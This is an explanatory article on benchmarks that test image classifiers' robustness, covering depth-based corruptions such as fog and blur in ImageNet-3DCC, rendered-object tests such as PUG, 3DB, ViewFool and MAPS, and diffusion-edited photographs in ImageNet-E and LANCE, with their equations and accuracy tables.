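$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

$R(x)$ is the clean picture at pixel $x$ and $I(x)$ is the foggy one. $A$ is the colour of the fog, and $t(x)$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. That share shrinks exponentially with the distance $d(x)$, and $\beta$ sets how thick the fog is.

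In an example with invented numbers, $\beta = 0.2$ per metre and the fog brightness is $A = 0.9$, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Two identical striped posts stand 2 and 10 metres from the camera. Their dark stripes have brightness 0.2 and their light stripes 0.6.

| | Post at 2 m | Post at 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Share of light that arrives, $t$ | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Dark stripe in the fog | 0.43 | 0.81 |
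| Light stripe in the fog | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Difference between the stripes (0.40 in clear air) | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The near post keeps two thirds of its contrast, and the far one almost vanishes. If a sheep stands in the foreground, a classifier that recognises it by its fleece would lose little, while one that relies on the green hillside behind it would lose most of its evidence. For categories such as "alp" or "volcano", the labelled object is usually far away, so the fog hides the object itself.

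### Errors at the edges of objects

Kar and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the depth data limits how realistic their corruptions can be, and they expect better depth networks to help. Object outlines are an obvious weak spot because depth networks tend to smooth a sudden jump in depth, say from a dog at 2 metres to a wall at 10, over several pixels. With the invented fog above, a pixel on the dog's ear that the network places at 6 metres gets $t = 0.30$ instead of 0.67, so the ear fades into a pale rim that no camera would record.

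Similar errors can affect the other corruptions. In a focus-blurred picture, a ring of sharp background may surround the subject, or the subject's own edge may go soft. In the point cloud, misplaced pixels float between the dog and the wall and streak when the camera moves. It is hard to predict whether these errors make classification harder or easier, because a halo might destroy the outline or emphasise it. Measuring the effect would require corrupting the same photographs with both true and estimated depth maps, then scoring a classifier on each version. Kar and colleagues ran that comparison for a different task, as described below.

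### Twelve of the 20 corruptions

Each corruption in 3DCC needs one of three kinds of input, and this largely determines which can be applied to ImageNet. The last column follows the code for running the ImageNet version in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard with a library of robust models.

| Group | Corruptions | Input described for 3DCC | Included in ImageNet-3DCC |
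|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of field | near focus, far focus | photograph and depth map | both |
| Camera motion | sideways blur, forward blur | photograph and depth map | both |
| Weather | fog | photograph and depth map | yes |
| Video | two kinds of compression, bit errors | photograph and depth map | all three |
| Lighting | flash, shadow, several lamps | 3D mesh | flash only |
| View changes | field of view, camera roll, camera pitch, jitter | 3D mesh or panorama | none |
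| Semantics | occlusion, scale | 3D mesh with labelled objects | none |
| Sensor | low-light noise, ISO noise, colour quantization | photograph only | all three |

A 3D mesh is a complete model of the scene's surfaces, including those the camera cannot see. To make a plant hide part of a fridge, the program must move the camera to a position where the plant blocks the view, and this requires a scan of the room. Kar and colleagues therefore use Replica, a dataset of scanned indoor scenes, for occlusion and view changes. ImageNet-3DCC omits all six corruptions that need a mesh, so it does not directly test unusual viewpoints.

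ImageNet-3DCC includes flash, which is surprising because Kar and colleagues describe all three lighting effects as rendered from a mesh. The likely reason is that a lamp at the camera's position lights exactly the surfaces the camera sees, so a depth map is enough to estimate how bright each one should be. A lamp off to the side casts shadows that depend on surfaces hidden from the camera.

The sensor corruptions use no 3D information. Low-light noise darkens the picture and adds the random grain that appears when a camera gets too little light. ISO noise adds similar grain without the darkening, and colour quantization reduces the number of available colour values. The video corruptions use depth to simulate camera movement, but the damage comes from the codec (the program that compresses video). Distance directly determines how much each part of the picture is degraded in only six of the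 12 corruptions: the two focus blurs, the two motion blurs, fog and flash. Only about half of an average over ImageNet-3DCC therefore reflects depth-dependent corruption.

### Matching severities to ImageNet-C

Severity 3 should mean about the same amount of damage in both benchmarks, or a comparison between them would mostly reflect how hard the programmers turned the dial. Kar and colleagues describe how they calibrated this on 16,000 images from Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes with known geometry. They measured damage with SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares a corrupted image $y$ with its clean original $x$ in one small window at a time:

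$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the two versions, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images have an SSIM of 1. If a corruption had a counterpart in ImageNet-C, as motion blur does, they adjusted its strength until its average SSIM over all images matched its counterpart's at each of the five severities. For the other corruptions, they chose increasing strengths that kept SSIM in a similar range.

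This matches the amount of change, but not where in the picture it occurs. Suppose the two posts in the fog example, with their surroundings, each fill half of the picture. Fog multiplies contrast by $t$, so without its brightness part and constants, SSIM is $2t/(1+t^2)$. This is 0.93 for the near half and 0.27 for the far half, about 0.60 on average. A uniform fog with $t = 0.33$ gives the same average, but the stripes on both posts then differ by 0.13, whereas the depth-based fog left a difference of 0.27 on the near post and 0.05 on the far one.

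At equal SSIM, the depth-based fog leaves the near post about twice as visible as fog that ignores depth does, and the far post less than half as visible. Whether it is harder for a classifier depends on how far away the labelled object is in each photograph. Many ImageNet photographs show their subject up close, and for these the more realistic fog may well be easier.

### Checks against After Effects and true depth

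If the corruptions are realistic, a model should fail on the same images under simulated blur as under real blur. Labelled data with real blur is scarce, so Kar and colleagues used Adobe After Effects, commercial visual-effects software, instead. They took scenes from Hypersim, a set of photorealistic computer-rendered interiors with exact depth, and made 200 near- and far-focused images with both their own program and After Effects. They then ran a network that predicts surface normals, the direction the surface at each pixel faces, on both versions of each image. Its errors on the two versions correlated at 0.80.

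A correlation can arise because some scenes are hard however they are blurred. To control for this, Kar and colleagues also compared the After Effects images with ImageNet-C's uniform defocus blur and with its shot noise, a corruption chosen to be unrelated. Both correlated more weakly than the depth-based blur did, so the depth-based blur captures something that the uniform blur misses.

For their second check, they used 1,280 corrupted images from Replica, where the true depth is known. They made three of the corruptions twice, once from the true depth and once from MiDaS's estimate, without adapting MiDaS to Replica. The surface-normal network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79.

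Neither check tests the full process that produces an ImageNet-3DCC image. The After Effects comparison used exact depth, and the Replica comparison did not measure realism against an outside standard. If the two kinds of mismatch were independent, the correlation between blur made from estimated depth and After Effects blur would be roughly 0.63 (0.80 × 0.79), although the 0.80 and 0.79 come from different scenes and partly different corruptions. Both datasets also consist of rooms, while ImageNet includes many animals and landscapes.

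The tasks also differ, since a surface-normal network makes a prediction for every pixel and a classifier makes one for the whole image. Damage anywhere in the frame therefore raises the surface-normal error, while a classifier can still be right when the background is blurred. The halos described earlier cover too few pixels to change an average over the image much, but they might matter more in classification because they lie on the object's outline. The correlation of 0.79 on surface normals is encouraging, but the correlation for classifiers could be higher or lower.

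A training experiment gives some independent support. Kar and colleagues took a surface-normal network already trained with ImageNet-C-style corruptions and trained it further with depth-based focus blur, motion blur and lighting added. The first three rows show average absolute error multiplied by 100, and the last row shows angular error.

| Test images | Without 3D training images | With 3D training images |
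|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C-style corruptions | 5.78 | 5.32 |
| 3DCC | 5.94 | 5.42 |
| After Effects focus blur | 6.50 | 4.94 |
| OASIS, ordinary photographs | 23.67 | 24.65 |

The error fell by 24% on the After Effects images and by 8 or 9% on the two sets of programmed corruptions. Training on the programmed blur helped most with the After Effects blur, which suggests that the two do not look very different to the network. The error rose slightly on the ordinary photographs in OASIS, though Kar and colleagues caution that results on this dataset can vary a lot because few of its pixels have labels.

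They also tested whether the new corruptions duplicate the old ones by measuring how strongly the surface-normal network's errors under one corruption correlated with its errors under another. The average correlation was 0.32 between pairs of ImageNet-C-style corruptions, 0.28 between pairs from 3DCC, and 0.30 between one of each. They conclude that the benchmarks overlap little. A 3DCC corruption also resembles an ImageNet-C one about as much as two ImageNet-C corruptions resemble each other, so 3DCC adds new corruptions, but not of a very different kind.

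### Results on ImageNet classifiers

Kar and colleagues took robust models from the ImageNet-C and RobustBench leaderboards and computed their mean corruption error (mCE) on both benchmarks. The models' training methods rely on augmentation, which alters the training images so that the network gets used to variation. AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of each photograph. DeepAugment passes photographs through an image-processing network with randomly altered weights. ANT adds random noise, including noise from a second network trained to cause as many classification errors as possible.

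All the models made many more mistakes on the corrupted images. Methods that did well on ImageNet-C generally did well on ImageNet-3DCC, but ANT beat AugMix on ImageNet-C and only performed similarly to it on ImageNet-3DCC. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix also improved the score much more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC. *3D Common Corruptions for Object Recognition* (Kar, Yeo and Zamir, 2022) concludes that ImageNet-3DCC exposes weaknesses that ImageNet-C does not capture.

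That conclusion is plausible, but the exceptions have more than one possible explanation. Years of competition on one leaderboard may have tuned the methods to the particular corruptions in ImageNet-C, in which case any new set of corruptions would shrink their lead, with or without depth. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes another such set, usually written ImageNet-C-bar, with ten corruptions chosen to look as unlike those in ImageNet-C as possible. Kar and colleagues note that results on dissimilar corruptions also followed the general trends of ImageNet-C. Isolating the effect of depth would require comparing uniform and depth-based versions of each blur on the same classifiers. The average over 12 corruptions cannot isolate it, because half of them hardly depend on distance.

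mCE values are also a poor basis for comparing the two benchmarks, because each has its own AlexNet baseline. A classifier that gets 45% of the images wrong on both would score 56 on the first and 60 on the second if AlexNet got 80% wrong on the first and 75% on the second. Comparing the ranking of models on each benchmark avoids this problem.

The mix of corruptions also affects the order. Kar and colleagues say they did not balance the types, for instance by including equal numbers of blurs and noises. Four of the 12 corruptions in the ImageNet version are blurs, three are video damage, and only one, fog, is weather. A method that lowers its corruption error by 10 points on every blur reduces its mCE by 3.3 points, while the same improvement on fog reduces it by 0.8. A research group mainly interested in driving in bad weather should look at the fog result on its own.

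Croce and colleagues added ImageNet-3DCC to RobustBench in May 2022, partly because existing models may have overfitted to ImageNet-C. They kept the leaderboard sorted by ImageNet-C, so doing well on the depth-based set does not raise a model's rank. The same update fixed evaluation code that had resized and cropped ImageNet-C images that were already the right size. This fix changed the order of the top two models, so small differences between neighbouring entries deserve little weight.

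The 2022 comparison covered models from the leaderboards of that time, and its specific findings are about augmentation methods. Web-scale models such as Perception Encoder are trained on web-scraped data that already contains blurry and grainy photographs. The more closely ImageNet-3DCC imitates such photographs, the more its pictures resemble what these models were trained on. It is still a fair test of whether they can recognise objects in such conditions, but a high score would not show that they can handle a kind of image absent from their training data.

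## What can a scene rendered from 3D models test?

ImageNet-3DCC changes the effects of the air and the lens on a photograph but leaves the object mostly unchanged. With a 3D model, a researcher can also turn, resize, repaint or relight the object, or put it somewhere else, while everything else in the scene stays fixed. A program then renders the scene, computing the picture a camera would take. If a classifier recognises a rendered mug in a kitchen but misses the same mug at the same angle and size in a forest, the change of background caused the mistake. A single ObjectNet photograph can't show which factor caused a mistake, because several factors change together.

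### How PUG renders its pictures

In *PUG* (Photorealistic Unreal Graphics), Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues (2023) render their scenes with Unreal Engine, software for making video games and film effects. They bought some of their assets, which are ready-made 3D objects and backgrounds, from the engine's online store and took others from Sketchfab, a website where people share 3D models.

They imported the assets into Unreal Engine, added controls for properties such as angle and size, and compiled the result into a program. A researcher describes a scene in a short Python script, and the program sets up the scene, freezes it and sends back a picture. Rendering a picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes about a second on one graphics processor. With 64 processors, the group rendered a companion set of 215,040 animal pictures in about an hour.

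PUG: ImageNet contains 88,328 pictures of 724 Sketchfab objects from 151 ImageNet categories. For each object, the group changed one factor at a time.

| Factor | Pictures per object | Settings | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 64 | from a beach to a space hangar | varies |
| Camera orientation | 18 | six angles each of yaw, pitch and roll | salt flats |
| Object orientation | 18 | six angles each of yaw, pitch and roll | salt flats |
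| Size | 6 | 0.5 to 1.6 times the default | salt flats |
| Texture | 9 | the original, plain colours, and surfaces such as grass or sky | salt flats |
| Light | 7 | white and six colours | opera |

Yaw turns the object or camera left or right, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tilts it sideways. The salt flats are the plainest background in the set.

This design needs 122 pictures per object, while combining the same settings in every possible way would take almost 8 million. However, the smaller set in PUG: ImageNet can't show whether two changes that are harmless separately become harmful together.

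### Accuracy by factor

A file lists the settings used to render each picture, so researchers can compute a separate accuracy for each factor. The camera-yaw score that Bordes and colleagues report, for example, comes from six pictures of each object, or 4,344 in all.

| Top-1 accuracy, % | ImageNet validation | Camera yaw | Object yaw | Object roll | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
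| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| BiT | 80.3 | 40.5 | 42.1 | 22.8 | 37.3 | 23.4 | 20.5 | 6.3 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.0 | 56.9 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| ViT-Base | 84.3 | 37.5 | 38.0 | 20.5 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.6 | 4.1 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 52.2 | 52.4 | 28.4 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 34.6 | 8.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9 | 41.7 | 41.6 | 20.9 | 40.1 | 34.4 | 24.4 | 5.7 |
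| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 52.3 | 51.8 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

Both CLIP models in the table were trained on LAION-400M. BiT is a ResNet trained on Google's private set of 300 million images. Swin and the two ViTs are transformers, a newer type of network.

Part of ResNet-50's fall from 81.5% to 38.1% may come from the 3D models rather than from moving the camera, because the validation photographs show different objects and the table has no column for the rendered objects in their default scene. Comparing the columns for rendered objects is safer. Every model does much worse when an object is tilted sideways (roll) than when it is turned on the spot (yaw), although only the yaw settings include the original orientation.

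The light column is the least trustworthy result, though it looks the most dramatic. The other single-factor tests all use the salt flats, but the light test uses the opera scene, so its low scores could come from that scene, the coloured lamps, or both. The column is still useful for ranking models, since all of them were tested on the same pictures.

Models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy can differ in how well they handle individual factors. BiT is 1.2 points below ResNet-50 on the validation set. It does slightly better when the object turns or changes size, but it is 9 points worse when the background changes and 3.6 points worse when the texture changes. Swin and ViT-Base are less than a point apart on ImageNet, yet Swin leads by 10 to 20 points on every factor. That looks more like a general advantage on these rendered objects than a strength on any one factor.

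CLIP ViT-L/14 roughly matches ViT-Large on camera yaw and beats it on size, despite being 13 points less accurate on ImageNet. One possible reason is that CLIP was trained on images scraped from the web, which include game screenshots and product renderings that ImageNet largely excludes. In that case, CLIP would be more familiar with the look of rendered images, whichever factor is varied.

Bordes and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on any factor. However, their p-values correspond to a sample of nine models, which is too small to rule out a substantial correlation. At that size, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to reach the usual significance threshold, and the correlation for camera roll was 0.61. Their appendix also lists BLIP, a captioning model, at below 1% on every factor, which probably reflects a problem with the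 set-up rather than poor robustness.

Rendering also lets researchers control the training data. Bordes and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the animal pictures, using 50 of the 64 backgrounds. It classified 80% of the animals correctly on the 14 backgrounds it had never seen. Accuracy was considerably lower when they trained it on only 30 backgrounds.

### Combined changes and a real room in 3DB

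Two years earlier, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) released *3DB*, a general tool for this kind of testing. The user supplies 3D models and chooses which properties may vary and how to search their combinations. Blender, a free 3D program, renders the scenes. Their case studies use one classifier, a ResNet-18 with 69.8% ImageNet accuracy, and 3D models for 16 categories.

The tool can vary two factors together, which PUG: ImageNet does not. The ResNet-18 was generally very accurate on an orange at twice the normal zoom, but it failed at that zoom in one sunlit mountain scene. Testing zoom and background separately would not have revealed this failure.

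The background also affected accuracy, which on average was a fifth as high on a grey pier as in a factory yard. Unexpectedly, with a coffee mug rendered in 408 settings, the classifier did best in front of skies and fields and worst indoors, where people usually keep mugs. The group attributes this to clutter, because accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose. So low accuracy on a background doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier has learned to associate the object with other places.

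New textures had a much larger effect. Leclerc and colleagues covered objects such as a teapot and a lemon in the skins of seven animals. On pictures that the ResNet-18 had classified correctly, its accuracy fell by 90–95%, and its predictions usually matched the skin instead of the shape. They then filled the mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee, changing nothing else. The model's prediction stayed the same across all the liquids for only 20.7% of the viewpoints.

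To see whether such failures happen outside a simulator, the group modelled a real studio room and chose ten rendered scenes per object, five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They rebuilt each scene in the room and photographed it. The classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. Agreement would be 50% if results on the renderings were unrelated to results on the photographs, so this is strong support for the method. But the test covered one classifier in one carefully modelled room, and agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and drill.

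### Searching for the worst viewpoint

PUG: ImageNet uses a fixed list of angles, which may miss the ones that fool a classifier most. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) searches for those angles. It first represents each object as a neural radiance field, a small network that learns an object's appearance from many pictures and can then render it from new directions. It then renders the object from a sample of viewpoints, checks the classifier's outputs, and shifts the sample towards viewpoints that cause mistakes. This finds a region of bad viewpoints, which is more useful than a single angle because nobody can place a real camera exactly.

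The program needs only the classifier's outputs. Dong and colleagues also found that viewpoints chosen to fool one classifier tend to fool others. They used the method to make ImageNet-V, a test set of 10,000 pictures of 100 objects, each from a different category. Transformers and larger models did better on ImageNet-V, while adversarial training and existing augmentation methods did not help much.

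Like ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V selects its pictures based on classifiers' mistakes. A low score shows that bad viewpoints exist, but gives little indication of how often they occur in ordinary photographs. Because ImageNet-V has only one object per category, it also can't distinguish a problem with teapots in general, for example, from a problem with one particular teapot. A larger set, ImageNet-V+, partly addresses this. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes it as 100,000 pictures of 1,000 objects, so each of the 100 categories has ten objects on average.

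### Varying nine factors at once in MAPS

Some newer rendered tests have a different purpose. *SpaRRTa* (2026), for example, uses Unreal Engine to test whether vision models can identify whether one object is in front of, behind, or beside another. For ImageNet classifiers, the closest successor to PUG is *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026). It provides 2,618 Sketchfab objects from 560 ImageNet categories and a Blender program that renders them on request. Users can vary nine factors continuously: the camera's distance, roll and two angles, the light's power and two angles, and the colour and saturation of a plain background.

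For their own experiment, they rendered 5,000 pictures of each object in 100 categories, varying all nine factors at once and spreading the settings evenly over each factor's range. For each picture they computed the classifier's margin,

$$y_c = z_c - \max_{i \neq c} z_i$$

where $z_c$ is its score for the correct category and the second term is its highest score for any other. The margin is positive when the classifier is right. They then fitted a regression that predicts the margin from the nine factors, so each factor gets a coefficient showing how strongly it moves the margin.

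The 20 networks tested were all trained only on ImageNet. Camera distance had the largest average effect, and the margin fell especially steeply when the camera looked from far above or below. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet have almost the same ImageNet accuracy (69.76% and 69.78%) but differ markedly in their sensitivity to background saturation and light power. Their average accuracy on the rendered pictures is also similar, which makes this cleaner evidence than the comparison of Swin and ViT-Base.

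The ranking of factors depends on how widely each one is varied. At the largest distance in MAPS, an object covers roughly 1/64 of the area it covers at the smallest, and people might also struggle with some of those images. Lighting had little effect in MAPS but gave the lowest scores in PUG: ImageNet. These results are compatible because MAPS varies the strength and direction of one lamp against a plain background, while PUG: ImageNet puts coloured light in an opera scene.

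### Doubtful objects and labels

All of these tests assume that the 3D model is a good example of its category. It is often unclear whether a low score comes from the changed factor or from a poor 3D model. To check their models, Leclerc and colleagues rendered the objects in easy poses on a white background. The ResNet-18 recognised the baseball every time, compared with 66% of ImageNet's baseball photographs, but it recognised the mug only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42% of the mug photographs. So rendered objects are not always harder to recognise than real ones, but the mug, which they used for several experiments, was hard to recognise even in easy poses.

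Bordes and colleagues selected their assets by hand, but they acknowledge that the quality varies significantly and that some pictures may show a partly hidden object. To check that the objects were recognisable, they ran a ResNet-101 on all 151 categories. It classified at least one picture correctly in every category except submarine, shirt and loupe. They therefore assume that most other failures are due to the changed factors.

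This check is easy to pass. The ResNet-101 scored 0.31% on locomotives, or about one picture in 320, which still counts as a pass. Random guessing among 1,000 categories would get at least one of 320 pictures right about 27% of the time. The check also covers whole categories, so a category can pass with one good asset and several bad ones.

Galella and colleagues checked each object separately with a program that renders a few scenes, moves towards those in which a classifier gives the correct category a higher probability, and repeats until the classifier gets one right. ViT-B/16 recognised 99.5% of the objects, typically after seven rounds of six pictures. Only five objects went unrecognised by all three classifiers in the check. These were mostly long objects such as trains, and ViT-B/16 recognised them once the camera could move closer.

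A search this persistent might also find a view in which a classifier accepts a wrong label. Running the search with deliberately wrong labels would show how often this happens. The short searches suggest that most of the objects are fine, but both checks rely on classifiers, so they can't show whether people would recognise the pictures that the classifiers get wrong.

Some of PUG's labels are also broader than ImageNet's. PUG has "fox", "wolf" and "cat", whereas ImageNet has only particular species and breeds. If the scoring accepts just one ImageNet class for each PUG label, a classifier that answers "kit fox" for a rendered red fox may be marked wrong for a reason unrelated to pose or lighting. The ResNet-101 scored about 6% on foxes and 5% on wolves.

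PUG: ImageNet also has fewer than five objects per category on average, and MAPS has a median of four. More pictures of the same object don't fix this. If accuracy varied from object to object with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points (an invented figure), the average for a category with five objects would be uncertain by about 16 points, and the average over all 724 objects by only 1.3. PUG's overall scores can therefore be fairly stable even where its scores for single categories are unreliable.

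## What does editing a real photograph reveal about a classifier?

A classifier may misclassify a rendered mug because the 3D model doesn't look enough like a mug. Editing a photograph largely avoids this problem, because the object comes from a real picture that the classifier has usually named correctly before the edit. ImageNet-E and LANCE, two test sets from 2023, contain ImageNet photographs in which a diffusion model has changed the background or another feature. Both are used to compare a classifier's answers before and after the edit.

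### Paired tests and their control

Suppose a classifier sees $n$ photographs and an edited copy of each. If it gets $b$ of them right before the edit and wrong afterwards, and $c$ of them wrong before and right afterwards, its accuracy drops by

$$\frac{b-c}{n}$$

Photographs that the classifier gets right both before and after an edit, or wrong both times, don't affect the change in accuracy. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 photographs, if an edit makes 90 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, accuracy drops by 7 percentage points, although 110 answers switched between right and wrong.

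A new background explains a drop in accuracy only if nothing else in the photograph changed. A rendering program can guarantee this, but a diffusion model redraws the picture and may alter a dog's fur while replacing the lawn behind it with a beach. A paired test therefore needs a control in which the editor processes the same photographs with no change requested. Any loss of accuracy on these control images is due to the editor.

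### How ImageNet-E edits a photograph

In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) started with 4,352 photographs, each with a mask marking the object's pixels. They kept only animals, in 373 categories, partly because their diffusion model drew people badly.

To edit a background, the program adds a moderate amount of noise to the photograph, and the diffusion model then removes it in 50 steps. After each step, the program puts the original animal back:

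$$x_{t-1} = M \odot x^{o} + (1-M) \odot x^{b}$$

Here $M$ is the mask (1 on the animal and 0 elsewhere), $x^{o}$ is the original photograph with a matching amount of noise, and $x^{b}$ is the diffusion model's latest version of the picture. The animal stays almost unchanged, and the model redraws the surroundings to fit it.

Li and colleagues wanted to control how busy the background is. Their measure uses the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. A clear sky needs few strong waves and a hedge needs many, so they add up the strengths of all the waves:

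$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum |\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{F}(x))|$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the transform and $\mathcal{A}$ extracts the strength of each wave. At every step the program estimates the finished picture, computes which pixel changes would raise $\mathcal{L}_c$, and pushes the denoising in that direction with strength $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 20$ gives busier backgrounds and $\lambda = -20$ gives plainer ones. A separate texture measure, based on how often different shades of grey lie next to each other, gave the same ordering. Counting only the fine waves produced noisy backgrounds instead of richly textured ones.

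Of two more versions, one uses backgrounds taken at random from other ImageNet photographs, and the other uses backgrounds that the program optimises to mislead a classifier. In the control, the program adds and removes the noise with $\lambda = 0$.

For the other edits, an inpainting network removes the animal and fills the gap. The program then resizes, moves or rotates the cut-out animal, and the diffusion model blends it into the empty scene in 25 steps. The animal fills 10%, 8% or 5% of the picture, or is as large as the frame allows. Position edits start from the 5% version because a large animal has little room to move. Including the control, there are 11 versions of each photograph and 47,872 images in total.

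### Accuracy drops on ImageNet-E

The table shows how many percentage points of top-1 accuracy each model loses. The last column averages all ten edits, including some without a column of their own, but not the control.

| Model | Accuracy before, % | Control | Plainer background | Busier background | Animal at 5% of picture | 5%, moved | Rotated | Average of ten edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
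| ResNet-50 | 92.7 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 13.4 | 21.3 | 26.5 | 25.1 | 15.7 |
| ViT-B | 95.4 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 14.5 | 18.8 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.4 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 9.5 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 7.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 80.0 | 4.9 | 11.6 | 15.3 | 25.3 | 28.9 | 21.6 | 19.1 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 82.0 | 0.7 | 4.8 | 13.6 | 25.5 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| ResNet-50, SIN | 91.6 | 2.2 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 24.2 | 29.2 | 27.2 | 17.0 |
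| ResNet-50, ANT | 91.9 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 11.9 | 21.5 | 26.7 | 25.2 | 16.2 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 93.5 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 21.4 | 27.1 | 22.4 | 14.7 |
| ResNet-50, many standard augmentations | 94.6 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 17.5 | 21.1 | 19.6 | 11.8 |

ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, loses less than half as much as ResNet-50. Li and colleagues report that models drop by an average of 9.2 points when the background is busier and 18.3 points when the animal fills 5% of the picture. They repeated the main edits on 10,919 photographs from 919 categories and found larger drops in much the same pattern.

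Plainer backgrounds also lowered every model's accuracy, although the group had expected objects to be easier to recognise against them. A busier background lowers ConvNeXt-B's accuracy by only about a point more than a plainer one, so most of its loss comes from the change of background rather than from complexity. The gap is six points for ResNet-50, so complexity matters more for that model.

The loss from shrinking the animal is harder to interpret. An animal that fills 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, a common input size, covers about as much area as a 50-pixel square. A classifier may therefore fail because detail is lost, even if it recognizes small objects well in sharper pictures. The position column also includes this loss, and moving the shrunken animal adds only about five points to it for ResNet-50.

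### What the unchanged images cost

Li and colleagues consider the drop on the control negligible compared with the effect of the edits. It is at most 2.1 points for the ordinary ImageNet-trained networks, but 3.2 to 6.0 points for the zero-shot CLIP models.

In the table, CLIP appears to lose more than ResNet-50 from busier backgrounds (15.3 points against 13.4). If we subtract each model's control drop, CLIP loses less (10.4 points against 11.4). Subtraction assumes that the editor's damage and the background's effect add up, which may not be quite true, but the order of the two models clearly depends on the control.

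The control also covers only the background edits. Size, position and rotation edits remove the animal and blend it back in, which could leave its own traces. Enlarging the animal as far as the frame allows uses the same procedure and lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only 2.7 points, so the procedure probably does little harm, unless the animal's larger size makes up for the damage.

### Models made robust for other tests

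Of the ResNet-50 versions, the adversarially trained network has the largest average drop, 19.0 points compared with 15.7 for the plain network. It also starts 10.7 points lower, so it trails the plain network on the edited images by more than the difference between their drops. It loses less than the plain network on simpler backgrounds and about the same on busier ones. Its drop is larger mainly when the animal shrinks, moves or rotates, or when the background is optimised to mislead. Li and colleagues found that the drops grew with the size of the pixel changes used in training.

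SIN trains on photographs repainted in other styles so that the network relies less on texture. It lowers ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C by about seven points, but on ImageNet-E its accuracy drops on average 1.3 points more than the plain network's. Li and colleagues show a possible reason with an example in which SIN labels a small sea urchin as an acorn, which has a similar outline and differs only in texture. ANT, which trains on noise, does half a point worse than the plain network, a difference too small to mean much with 4,352 photographs per edit.

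Robustness to corruptions doesn't reliably carry over to ImageNet-E, but the two kinds of robustness conflict only to a limited degree. On ImageNet-E, AugMix improves on the plain network by one point, and a ResNet-50 trained with many standard augmentations improves on the plain network by four.

The group also replaced the backgrounds of some training photographs at random, and a ResNet-50's ordinary validation accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.0%. Only 8,781 training photographs had the masks needed for this. If the two training runs were otherwise identical, the gain is surprisingly large and supports the view that ResNet-50 had relied too much on backgrounds.

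### How LANCE edits a photograph through its caption

ImageNet-E needs a mask for every photograph and offers a fixed list of edits. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model to generate the edits. A captioning model first describes the photograph. The language model then rewrites one element of the caption, which can be the subject, the object, the background, an adjective or the domain (for example, "painting" instead of "photo"). This language model is LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on about 600 caption edits written by GPT-3.5 so that it changes only one element. A filter discards rewrites that are too close in meaning to the category name, since these might change the label.

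Stable Diffusion then has to change the photograph to match the new caption and leave everything else as it was. This is difficult because changing one word in a caption can produce a completely different picture. The program therefore first looks for starting noise from which Stable Diffusion would rebuild the original photograph. It runs the denoising backwards from the photograph to noise and records the intermediate images $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$.

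Running forwards again from that noise doesn't quite return to the photograph, because strong text guidance magnifies small errors. Null-text inversion corrects the drift. For the noise prediction that guidance makes without the caption, the network receives the embedding of an empty text, $\varnothing_k$. At each step, the program adjusts this embedding to minimise

$$\left\| z_{k-1} - S_{k-1}(\hat z_k, \varnothing_k, c) \right\|^2$$

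where $\hat z_k$ is the current image, $c$ the original caption and $S_{k-1}$ one denoising step. The adjusted embeddings keep the forward run close to the recorded path, so it ends near the original photograph. The diffusion model's weights stay the same.

The program then repeats the run with the rewritten caption. To preserve the layout, it reuses the original run's attention maps for some steps. These maps determine how parts of the picture influence each other. Changing the background requires fewer reused steps than making a small change, so the program tries different numbers of reused steps. Finally, it filters the results with CLIP, checking that the change in the image matches the change in the caption and that the new image fits the new caption better than the old one.

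### LANCE's drops and controls

Prabhu and colleagues used 15 ImageNet categories for which classifiers rely heavily on context, such as "dog sled" and "hockey puck". They started with 50 validation photographs per category and obtained 781 edited images.

| Top-1 accuracy, % | Original | Control (rebuilt, same caption) | One random word changed | LANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
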